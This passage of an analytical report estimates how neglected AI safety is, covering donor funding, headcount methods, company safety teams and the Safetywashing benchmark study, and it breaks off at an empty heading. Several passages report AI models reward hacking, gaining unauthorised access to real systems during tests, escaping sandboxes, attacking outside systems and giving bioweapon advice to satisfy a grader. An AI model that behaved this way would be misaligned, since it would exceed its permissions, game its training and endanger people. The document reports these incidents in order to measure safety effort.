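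A donor or job-seeker whose work will take effect in three years needs to know what the field will look like then, and Oehlsen's definition of neglectedness allows for this. One way to account for future funding is to convert the new donors' assets into expected annual giving. Smith quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, as saying that if these donors spent 10% of their assets a year, as Ransohoff assumed, they would give around $40 billion annually across all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would come to about $2 billion a year, more than Manifund expects from all funders in 2026. Berger added that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much it will receive, because the Anthropic donors are individuals who will make their own decisions.

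Past cases suggest that 10% is too high for the first few years. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth about $600 million on paper. A forecast for 2024 assumed that the gift would yield $300 million in cash, which the institute would distribute at $30 million a year over ten years. Excluding spending on its own campaigns, the institute granted about $5 million in 2024 and $7 million in 2025, or roughly 2% of the $300 million each year. The Navigation Fund, with an endowment of about $1 billion, gave $4 million in its first year and over $60 million by 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year is about 0.6% of $180 billion.

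A further refinement is to discount by probability:

expected annual flow = assets × chance that the donors hand them over × share paid out each year × share for AI safety

For the Anthropic founders, a 60% chance, a 5% payout rate and a 30% AI share would give $37.8 billion × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3, or about $340 million a year. These inputs are only illustrative. Using 90%, 10% and 50% gives $1.7 billion a year, while using 30%, 2% and 10% gives $23 million, 75 times less. The formula is still useful because it shows that the payout rate and the AI share matter as much as the size of the pledge, which gets most of the attention.

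Adding an expected flow to the resource total makes the field look too crowded. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth k/R, where R is the resource total and k is a constant, and the average of 1/R is higher than 1 divided by the average of R. If annual funding is equally likely to stay at $1.85 billion or rise by $5 billion to $6.85 billion, the average total is $4.35 billion. But the expected value of the next dollar is the average of k/1.85 billion and k/6.85 billion, which is about k/2.91 billion. Using the average total would understate that value by about a third. An analyst should therefore estimate the value in each scenario first and then weight the results by probability.

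Expected money can even make an early grant more valuable. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly because a wave of new funding may arrive and organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes resources more valuable now than in two years. If that is right, a funder should treat the pledges as competition when saving money to give in 2029, but not when funding a new research group in 2026. For a grant that pays for work this year, it makes sense to leave unspent assets out of the total and report them separately.

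Several kinds of evidence would narrow the disagreement. The OpenAI Foundation could publish its AI grants with payment dates, which it hadn't done by 1 November 2026. If Anthropic lists its shares, analysts should first watch how much the founders irrevocably transfer to charities. Transfers into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants whenever they like, would make the pledges firmer but wouldn't show that the money had funded any work. Two or three years of payouts from those accounts would show whether 1% or 10% is closer to the truth and how much goes to AI safety. Analysts would also need to check whether existing funders cut back in response. The most direct sign that new money was using up good opportunities would be a fall in what the next grant achieves, for instance if Coefficient could no longer find projects for outside donors that were two to five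 times as cost-effective as its own marginal grants.

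## Who counts as working on AI safety: headcount estimates

The 80,000 Hours scoring table treats one full-time worker as equivalent to $100,000 a year, so the $566 million that funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025 would correspond to about 5,700 people. The main headcount for that year, from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is only about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with about 600 in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. Some of the increase is real growth, but McAleese also changed whom he counted.

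### How McAleese made the 2025 estimate

McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations. He then estimated the staff of each from its website, team page, LinkedIn and published work, and describes the final number as "an intuitive guess". For AI companies, he relied on research agendas and publications. For non-technical organisations, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

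He then added up the organisations active in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals. The best fit for technical staff was exponential growth of 21% a year.

That growth rate is less reliable than the headcount because the model counts each organisation's current staff in every year since its founding. For example, it counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. When a commenter recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high.

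The model therefore can't measure hiring at existing organisations. It estimates that the technical organisations that existed in 2022 had 386 staff that year, whereas McAleese counted 300 at the time. His exact figure for 2025 is 604, which means growth of 16% a year from 386, or 26% a year from 300. The lower rate leaves out hiring at existing organisations, and the higher one includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that he found only later.

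One commenter inferred that safety was growing more slowly than capabilities research, which he estimated was growing by 30–40% a year, partly because OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000. But McAleese's model doesn't count hiring at existing organisations on the safety side, so the comparison is weak evidence about which field is growing faster.

### Errors in the list

The first version listed Apart Research, an AI safety research group, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a commenter noticed, McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30. Other readers suggested corrections for organisations they knew. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was listed at 10, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. Another commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed at 25, but a researcher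 there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing the most advanced AI, and expected something similar at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The table applies these corrections one after another to the active organisations in the first version. It uses 40 for DeepMind and, as an assumption, also uses a quarter for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

| Correction | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
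|---|---|---|---|
| None | 624 | 489 | 1,113 |
| Apart Research: 50 to 30 | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI: 10 to 18 | 612 | 489 | 1,101 |
| Google DeepMind: 30 to 40 | 622 | 489 | 1,111 |
| Leverhulme Centre: 25 to 6 | 622 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute: 15 to 4 | 622 | 459 | 1,081 |

The corrections mostly cancel out. Together they lower the total by 3% and raise the neglectedness score by less than 0.03 points. McAleese later raised his non-technical total from 489 to 500, which has a similarly small effect.

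The company figures could be further off. McAleese lists 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 10 non-technical staff each at DeepMind and OpenAI, for a total of 110. When a commenter was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind numbers were so small, McAleese replied that he had included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he might have underestimated them because the companies were growing fast. Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at four companies in her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and got about 373. Using her figure instead of McAleese's 110 would add about 260 people, far more than all the other corrections combined, but would lower the score by only 0.2 points.

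Missing organisations are harder to correct for. Commenters named Chinese research groups, "responsible AI" initiatives at American universities and dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work as omissions. The 2025 list also has no general row for people outside the listed organisations. The 2022 estimate had one for about 80 independent researchers, academics and participants in training programmes, so its total of 300 technical staff included some people whom the 2025 total of 600 excludes.

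One commenter estimated the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022, McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but his 2025 data put it above 100. If each new edition includes people the previous one missed, the true number today might be 50–100% higher than the current count, or about 900 to 1,200 technical staff. But McAleese explained that part of the revision came from a change of model. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, which gives lower figures for past years than assuming constant staff. The revisions therefore overstate the undercount by an unknown amount.

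Much of the fivefold growth in non-technical staff comes from a broader definition. In 2022 McAleese counted researchers who worked to reduce existential risk, and he put the Leverhulme Centre at about 4 after commenters objected to his first figures. His 2025 estimate for the centre was 25. If a quarter of those 25 fit the 2022 definition, the centre grew from 4 to about 6, and almost all of the apparent increase came from counting its other staff.

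### Staff at safety organisations and people who do safety work

Besides questioning the number for his own group, the researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI had a more basic objection. He said McAleese had really estimated how many people work at AI safety organisations, which probably underestimates how many work on AI safety. Some employees of safety organisations work on other things, but many people do safety work elsewhere, including academics who focus on it almost completely without calling it that. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count would leave this researcher out.

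A count based on people adds up the share of time that each person spends on safety, wherever they work. Suppose that 1,100 people at safety organisations spend 80% of their time on it, and 5,000 researchers elsewhere spend 20%. The first group contributes 880 full-time equivalents and the second 1,000. The total is 1,880, whereas an organisation-based count would give 1,100. These time shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how a large group of part-time contributors could do more safety work than everyone at safety organisations.

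### What makes research AI safety research

Counting people by what they do requires a definition of safety work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three in *What Is AI Safety?* They defend the Safety Conception, under which a research project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers and organisations use this conception in practice. The Engineering Conception includes work that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and analysing how likely they are.

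| Work | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing bias in a hiring system | Yes | No, or marginal | Only if it uses safety-engineering methods |
| Making a current model robust to attacks | Yes, if the aim is to reduce harm | Only if it is meant to prevent catastrophes | Yes |
| Theoretical arguments that advanced AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
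| Proposals to license large training runs | Yes | Yes, if they target catastrophic risk | No |
| Using AI to create new forms of political representation | No | No | No |

The Safety and Catastrophic Conceptions classify research by its purpose, as does the 80,000 Hours rule of counting only direct effort. A test based on technical content would count any research whose results help with the problem, whatever the motive. Suppose two researchers develop equally good ways to detect when a model misreports its reasoning. One fears an AI takeover, and the other wants a more reliable product. Both would count under a content test, but only the first would count under a motive test.

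A commenter on an 80,000 Hours headcount objected that it left out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of people working directly on existential risk. The commenter is right if the goal is to estimate diminishing returns, because work done for other reasons also uses up opportunities.

Motive is more useful for predicting what people will do next. A researcher who fears a takeover will probably choose another problem relevant to that risk, while one who wants a better product may move on to speed or cost. But motives are hard to observe, so analysts often have to infer them from an employer's mission or a researcher's public statements, which brings back the problem of counting by organisation.

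Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly ask which researchers should share a discipline and take part in political debates about AI. Their definition may suit that purpose but not a neglectedness estimate, where the headcount has to cover the same harms as the estimate of scale. For example, researchers who study bias in hiring should be counted only if scale includes that kind of harm and not just extinction.

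### A count based on the content of papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025) apply a content test on a large scale in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model decide which were relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

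They classified each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. They found 2,874 "pure safety" papers, which matched only safety keywords. They classified authors the same way across all their papers and found 9,634 pure safety authors, about 16 times McAleese's technical headcount.

Most of those authors probably aren't full-time safety researchers. Only 1,233 had two or more papers in the collection, so 87% appeared just once in six years. Another 2,328 authors with at least two papers had worked on both safety and ethics, and some of them may do more safety research than many of the pure safety authors. McAleese's total of 1,100 is close to 1,233, but this doesn't confirm his estimate, because almost half of his total is non-technical staff, who may never publish at these conferences.

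The collection also misses a lot of technical work. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same work twice. The databases they used did not yet include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. A safety team that publishes mainly on its own website could be missing entirely.

Converting papers into FTEs requires an estimate of the labour behind each paper. The 2,874 pure safety papers average 479 a year, which equals 479 FTEs if each paper takes one person-year of work, 240 if it takes half a person-year, and 958 if it takes two. Safety research has grown since 2020, so the average over the whole period probably understates the current figure.

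The data also show roughly how much the definition matters. Including the ethics and mixed papers multiplies the number of papers by 2.24. If headcount rose in the same proportion, the neglectedness score would fall by 0.7 points. However, some of the ethics papers would not meet the Safety Conception, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work whose main goal is justice for people already harmed or transparency for its own sake.

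### The 80,000 Hours headcounts

In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* reported that about 400 FTEs were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research. The count included researchers, engineers and other staff, but only for the time they spent on existential risk. It excluded people still training for the field and engineers building systems that safety researchers might use but that had another main purpose.

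The author estimated the number in three ways and took the geometric mean. The last row of the table shows the geometric mean recalculated from the published means.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
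| McAleese's 2022 list, adjusted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The close agreement between the first and third estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because both start from lists of known organisations and people and can miss anyone not listed. One commenter found that AI Watch omitted several established safety groups, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The estimate based on Leech's method is much higher because it includes a share of academic research. The author adjusted that share to fit the rule against counting indirect work, but the estimate still raises the geometric mean from about 340 to 419.

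The author also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. Adding 800 to the 400 would lower the neglectedness score from 6.8 to 5.8. There is a good case for including people in complementary roles, because the scoring table uses "full-time staff" and a research group needs people to run its finances and hire its researchers.

The estimate took about two days, and its author doubted that more work would change it enough to affect decisions. An earlier version, made in three or four hours, had given 300. The difference between 300 and 400 is only 0.25 points on the scale. Including support staff makes a much larger difference, but whether to include them depends mainly on the definition, which more research can't settle.

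80,000 Hours cites McAleese's 1,100 in its current profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, but suspects that the figure is too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, not all of them on power-seeking AI, but doesn't explain how it arrived at this number. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the score is 5.0, compared with 5.9 for McAleese's total.

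The profile also cites the old figure of 300 for 2022, although 80,000 Hours had raised it to 400 in December of that year. The 300 covers direct work on catastrophic risk, while the newer estimate of a few thousand covers a broader set of risks and organisations, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't measure growth. For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000–4,000 employees. That figure includes all staff, so it isn't equivalent to a count of people working on particular AI risks. But the charity is one of many environmental organisations, so a stricter count would hardly make environmental protection look as neglected as AI safety.

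### What a defensible census would require

A better census would start with a written definition of the harms it covers. It would publish its decisions on borderline cases, such as robustness research at a company that makes self-driving cars. Two people could classify the same sample of researchers independently and report how often they disagreed. Separate totals for catastrophic risk and for all harms from AI would let readers choose the one they need.

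A useful headcount would separate researchers, support staff and trainees. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If the average fellowship were three months of full-time work, they would add up to 500 to 625 FTEs, about half of McAleese's total for the whole field. Fellows do some useful research, but many will be counted again the next year as employees.

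Finding people outside safety organisations is harder. One solution is to compile two lists of names by different methods, for example from organisations' websites and from the authors of relevant papers, and see how much they overlap. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way:

total number of people = (people on list A × people on list B) / people on both lists

Suppose list A has 600 people, list B has 500, and 150 appear on both. List A then contains 30% of the people on list B. If it also contains 30% of everyone in the field, the field has 2,000 people, although the two lists together include only 950. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. Well-known researchers are probably more likely to be on both, in which case the true number is above 2,000. People with no public role, such as engineers who never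 publish, could be missing from both lists, so the census would also need information from their employers.

A survey of a random sample could then estimate what share of their time people spend on safety. If the average were 60%, 2,000 people would make 1,200 FTEs. The survey should also ask when respondents started working on safety and how they divided their time in earlier years. Combined with employers' past staff numbers, the answers would give a growth rate that includes hiring at existing organisations. That rate wouldn't rise just because the census had found more people who were already in the field.

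## Company safety teams and capabilities research that also makes systems safer

Tallies of philanthropic grants leave out most of what AI companies spend on safety, and the companies rarely publish the figure. In 2023, McAleese estimated it for four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a start-up called Conjecture) with a simple formula:

annual contribution = size of safety team × average wage × 2

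The doubling allows for costs other than wages. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to an employee's gross salary, and the employee also needs an office, equipment and computing power. McAleese chose the multiplier after looking at two non-profits' tax returns. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. The formula gave $32 million a year for the four companies together, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This is roughly what donors would have paid to run the same teams as non-profits. He thought the estimate was probably too low, because companies spend much more on compute.

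Compute is the main reason the estimate is now obsolete. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Most of this presumably went on serving customers and training models, but if just 1% went on safety work, that would be about $90 million in six months, almost three times the old annual figure for four companies. Some safety measures need a much larger share. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) describes monitoring whose compute use depends on how much OpenAI runs its models, not on how many safety researchers it employs, so a multiplier taken from small non-profits can't account for it.

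### Counting safety staff from outside

The best public headcount is still in Olson's column of March 2026. The companies declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their 11,000 or more employees. The version republished in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, explains that Glass.ai counted broadly. It included safety fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounty schemes (which reward people for reporting flaws), and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health.

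OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that 119, the figure for its own staff, "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams. This is plausible, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of the company's safety goals need people from many departments. A search of job titles would miss an infrastructure engineer who spends a third of the year isolating training runs. Without figures from Anthropic, nobody outside the company can tell whether the true number is 150 or 1,000.

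Reorganisations make the count harder to update. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research functions under a new vice-president in July. After such a merger, staff might continue the same work, or the company might quietly move them to other projects. In either case, a new LinkedIn search could find fewer safety staff.

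Total staff numbers have probably changed too. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the company had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months, which implies at least 5,000 employees. The 119 safety staff would be 2.4% of 5,000, but the safety team has probably also grown since March.

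McAleese's formula can give a rough floor for company spending in 2026. If average pay were $500,000 (an assumption), 373 people would cost $373 million a year. Adding this to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from philanthropic funders would lower the neglectedness score by 0.16 points. If the companies spend $2 billion a year once compute and part-time contributors are included, the score falls by 0.64 points instead. So company spending matters, but uncertainty about it affects the score less than the hundredfold differences that come from counting all academic AI research.

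### What companies call safety

A single company total mixes work on very different harms. The table sorts it into five classes. The judgements about customer demand are rough.

| Class | Examples | Do customers pay for it? | Treatment when scale covers only catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Finding out why models cheat or exceed their instructions | Partly | Count in full |
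| Dangerous-capability testing | Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Rarely | Count in full |
| Misuse safeguards | Blocking requests for malware; protecting teenagers | Partly | Count the work on catastrophic misuse |
| Security | Protecting model weights and customer data; containing models during training | Largely | Count the work that protects or contains models |
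| Product reliability | Reducing errors and outages | Yes | Leave out or give a small weight |

Companies categorise their safety work differently. Anthropic's roadmap lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Its *voluntary commitments* describes research on emergent risks, such as AI systems that do AI research autonomously, and separate tests by its Safeguards team of how robust its usage policies are. On its alignment blog, Anthropic also distinguishes a safeguards research group from the larger organisation that builds deployment infrastructure and maintains user policies. This distinction matters to a donor because published research on safeguards may use up opportunities that the donor could have funded, whereas only Anthropic can run filters on its own products.

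OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists both a tool for stopping AI workloads and new protections for teenagers. Both are worthwhile, but an analyst whose estimate of scale covers only catastrophes should count only the tool. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes an OpenAI vacancy for someone to explain the company's technical safety work to outsiders, including its remaining uncertainties. Communications staff like this are harder to classify, because the same job could involve both contributing to safety, such as by helping other laboratories learn from a failed test, and work that mainly improves the company's reputation and shouldn't count.

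Outside evaluators can also be counted twice. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. Apollo's headcount already includes these people, so OpenAI adds only the compute it provides and the time its own researchers spend helping.

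### The 150 product engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how much a count of safety resources depends on these definitions. The company disclosed in August that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a security drive that began in early April. Researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their previous work.

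A headcount taken in May would have added all 150 engineers to the 119 that Glass.ai found, for a total of 269. But if the engineers stayed for three months, they contributed only 37.5 FTEs over the year, which makes the annual figure about 157. Anthropic doesn't say how many worked on each of the three subjects, but if they were split evenly, counting only those who worked on security would add 12.5 FTEs and make the annual figure about 132.

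Annualising affects Anthropic's neglectedness score more than the choice of classes does. It lowers the figure from 269 to 157, which raises the score by 0.47 points. Leaving out the reliability and privacy classes raises the score by another 0.15.

Even the security share is hard to assign to one purpose. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which hinders thieves and makes it harder for a model to reach the internet. An analyst could reasonably count all the security work at full weight, give reliability and privacy a small weight or none, and state the assumed split.

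### Delays and pauses

Some of the largest sacrifices companies make for safety don't appear in any safety budget. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning for its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, where a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has paused internal training, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and introduced requirements that slow its releases.

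A rough calculation shows how large these costs could be. Anthropic's computing bill averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of the year. If the Mythos Preview run used a tenth of that, the three discarded days cost about $15 million, nearly half of McAleese's annual estimate for four companies. Lost sales could cost much more. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was about $16.7 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Delaying a model that would have raised revenue by 10% for a month would therefore cost about $560 million, minus any purchases customers only postponed.

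Analysts use a resource total to judge how far returns have diminished, and sales lost to a delay don't pay for any research. A delay that costs $560 million uses up no more research opportunities than one that costs $56 million. The case for counting lost sales is that otherwise a company gets no credit for holding back its best model, while a rival gets credit for hiring ten more testers. Still, it makes more sense to count the work done during a pause, such as Anthropic's overhaul of its training environments, and to report lost revenue separately as evidence of what the company will give up for safety. If the problem is defined so that slower development is part of the solution, a delay does count as effort, but it should be weighted by how much it reduces risk rather than by its cost.

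The term "pause" also needs a definition. Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk environments. These statements can both be true because most of Anthropic's training could continue during that pause.

### Would companies do this work anyway?

One view is that company safety work is ordinary product development. Customers don't want an AI agent that damages their systems, and companies don't want lawsuits. Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers who each brought in at least $1 million over a year, and all of them could go elsewhere. Its prospectus lists 88 risk factors, and Mint reports that the first is about models behaving in unintended or misaligned ways. Such a company has good commercial reasons to pay for safety, so much of the work wouldn't count under the direct-effort rule.

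Donors, though, have reason to take this work into account because companies would do it anyway. If every large AI company is going to improve its defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), a donor who funds similar research will add less. The donor should then either lower the estimate of solvability or include the companies' work in a weighted total, weighted by its value.

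Others accept that useful work counts whatever its motive but doubt that commercial demand covers the worst risks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage, and could halve that chance for $5 billion a year. The expected saving to its shareholders is at most $500 million a year, so they wouldn't pay, even though the expected saving to the world is $50 billion a year. Anthropic tells prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports, and no company could pay compensation for those.

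This year's incidents offer some support for this argument. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during evaluations, which customers never see, and the company admits that its spring security drive missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Misuse enforcement can also conflict with sales. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, which would be $1.7–2.3 billion over nine months. But some of that revenue probably came from rival laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to stop them.

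Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. Anthropic does say it wants a coordinated mechanism for the whole industry. A prospectus is written to attract investors, so the company's decision in the spring to stop work on most new features is probably better evidence. In March, former employees told Olson that they had rarely seen safety concerns hold a model back. Such delays have since become more common at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but most followed embarrassing public incidents, so they don't show what the companies would do without outside pressure.

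The two views are easier to reconcile one type of work at a time. Commercial demand probably covers most reliability work and much security work. It is weakest for risks that would appear only in future systems or whose victims aren't customers, so a company's total safety spending is a poor measure of how neglected those risks are.

### How the same research can serve both ends

Training on human feedback is the best-known example of capabilities research that also improves safety. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict their choices, and the main model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Companies use this method both to make chatbots safer, by teaching them to refuse dangerous requests, and to make them more useful, by teaching them to follow instructions. Few people would pay for a chatbot that didn't follow instructions.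 McAleese listed the method among the companies' contributions to safety.

As Leech argued, robustness makes a system both safer and a better product. Interpretability research could also serve both purposes, by revealing that a model is deceiving its users and by helping engineers find out why it fails at a profitable task. Critics fear that such research makes dangerous systems easier to build. Some researchers reply that attempts to understand networks in full detail have so far done little to make them more capable.

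Anthropic's checks on its training environments may be one of the larger recent safety spillovers from capabilities work. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Fixing broken tasks should make the model more useful, even apart from any safety benefit. To see what happens without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that previous models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, this model was prone to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and it would give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved better, as did several public models. These results come from simulations, and the company has an interest in showing that its quality control works,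 but they suggest that routine engineering can reduce serious misbehaviour.

### The "Safetywashing" study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely measures of safety track measures of capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination explained 70.8% of the variation and gave each model a capabilities score. They oriented each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between that benchmark and the capabilities score.

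The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on overseeing very capable systems | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
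| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

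About half of the benchmarks largely measured general capability. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on these benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing. They found similar correlations between benchmark scores and training compute, which was known or could be estimated for 21 of the 26 models.

The results also show why "robustness" and "alignment" are each too broad for a single spillover weight. An older robustness test called ANLI had an 81.5% correlation with capabilities, while all three jailbreak tests had negative correlations. Scores on preference tests such as MT-Bench improved with capability, but sycophancy got worse. Training on feedback from people who are pleased by flattery can't fully explain the sycophancy, because the correlation was almost the same for base models, which haven't had chat training.

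Even the choice of metric can reverse the result. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language test. It adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. The calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

These correlations can't serve as relevance weights. Suppose ten models are ranked by capability, and each is 0.1 points safer than the one below it on a 100-point scale. The rank correlation is 100%, but the most capable model is less than one point safer than the least capable. A relevance weight also depends on how much each improvement costs and how much it reduces real risk, neither of which the study measured. The study didn't cover interpretability, because the area had no well-established benchmarks.

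What a high correlation implies for neglectedness depends on what the benchmark measures. If it measures something that matters for safety, companies are already improving it as they scale up, and that part of the problem is less neglected than safety budgets suggest. If it measures only capability, there is no real spillover, and research that targets the benchmark shouldn't count as safety effort. Ren and colleagues think safety researchers should concentrate on problems that would persist as models grow. They also warn that people often classify research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Any count based on team membership, including Glass.ai's, has this weakness.

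The 2024 correlations apply to the models of that time, and the researchers recommended checking them again whenever training methods change. Anthropic's 2026 experiment is a reason to do so, because its model pursued high scores so strongly that it became more dangerous. Better question-answering wouldn't reveal this kind of failure.

### Zero, partial and negative weights

Leaving capabilities research out of the total gives it a weight of zero. A partial weight credits it for its spillovers, and a negative weight treats it as doing more harm than good. Suppose direct effort is $500 million a year and capabilities research costs $20 billion:

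| Weight on capabilities research | Resource total | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5 billion | 3.65 |
| 1% | $700 million | 4.31 |
| 0 | $500 million | 4.60 |
| −1% | $300 million | 5.05 |
| −3% | −$100 million | None |

Giving capabilities research even a small weight greatly changes the count of existing resources, because there is so much more of it than direct safety work. A weight of zero is a sensible default when nobody can say whether the research's net effect is good or bad, provided that the analyst considers known spillovers when judging solvability.

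Some critics would apply a negative weight even to company safety teams. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that tools for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them. It also says that safety researchers can't keep up as other engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. If this is right, the $373 million estimated above for company staff could count as a negative contribution. A commenter in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked* pointed to benefits beyond research output. Safety staff can see what is happening inside the company, and colleagues who build more capable systems may take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who worries about them.

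Neither side has measured these effects. They probably differ between projects, so giving every company researcher the same negative weight would be a mistake. For example, a test for biological-weapons knowledge helps a company commercially much less than a better way to make models follow instructions.

### Opposing spending and safety-to-capabilities ratios

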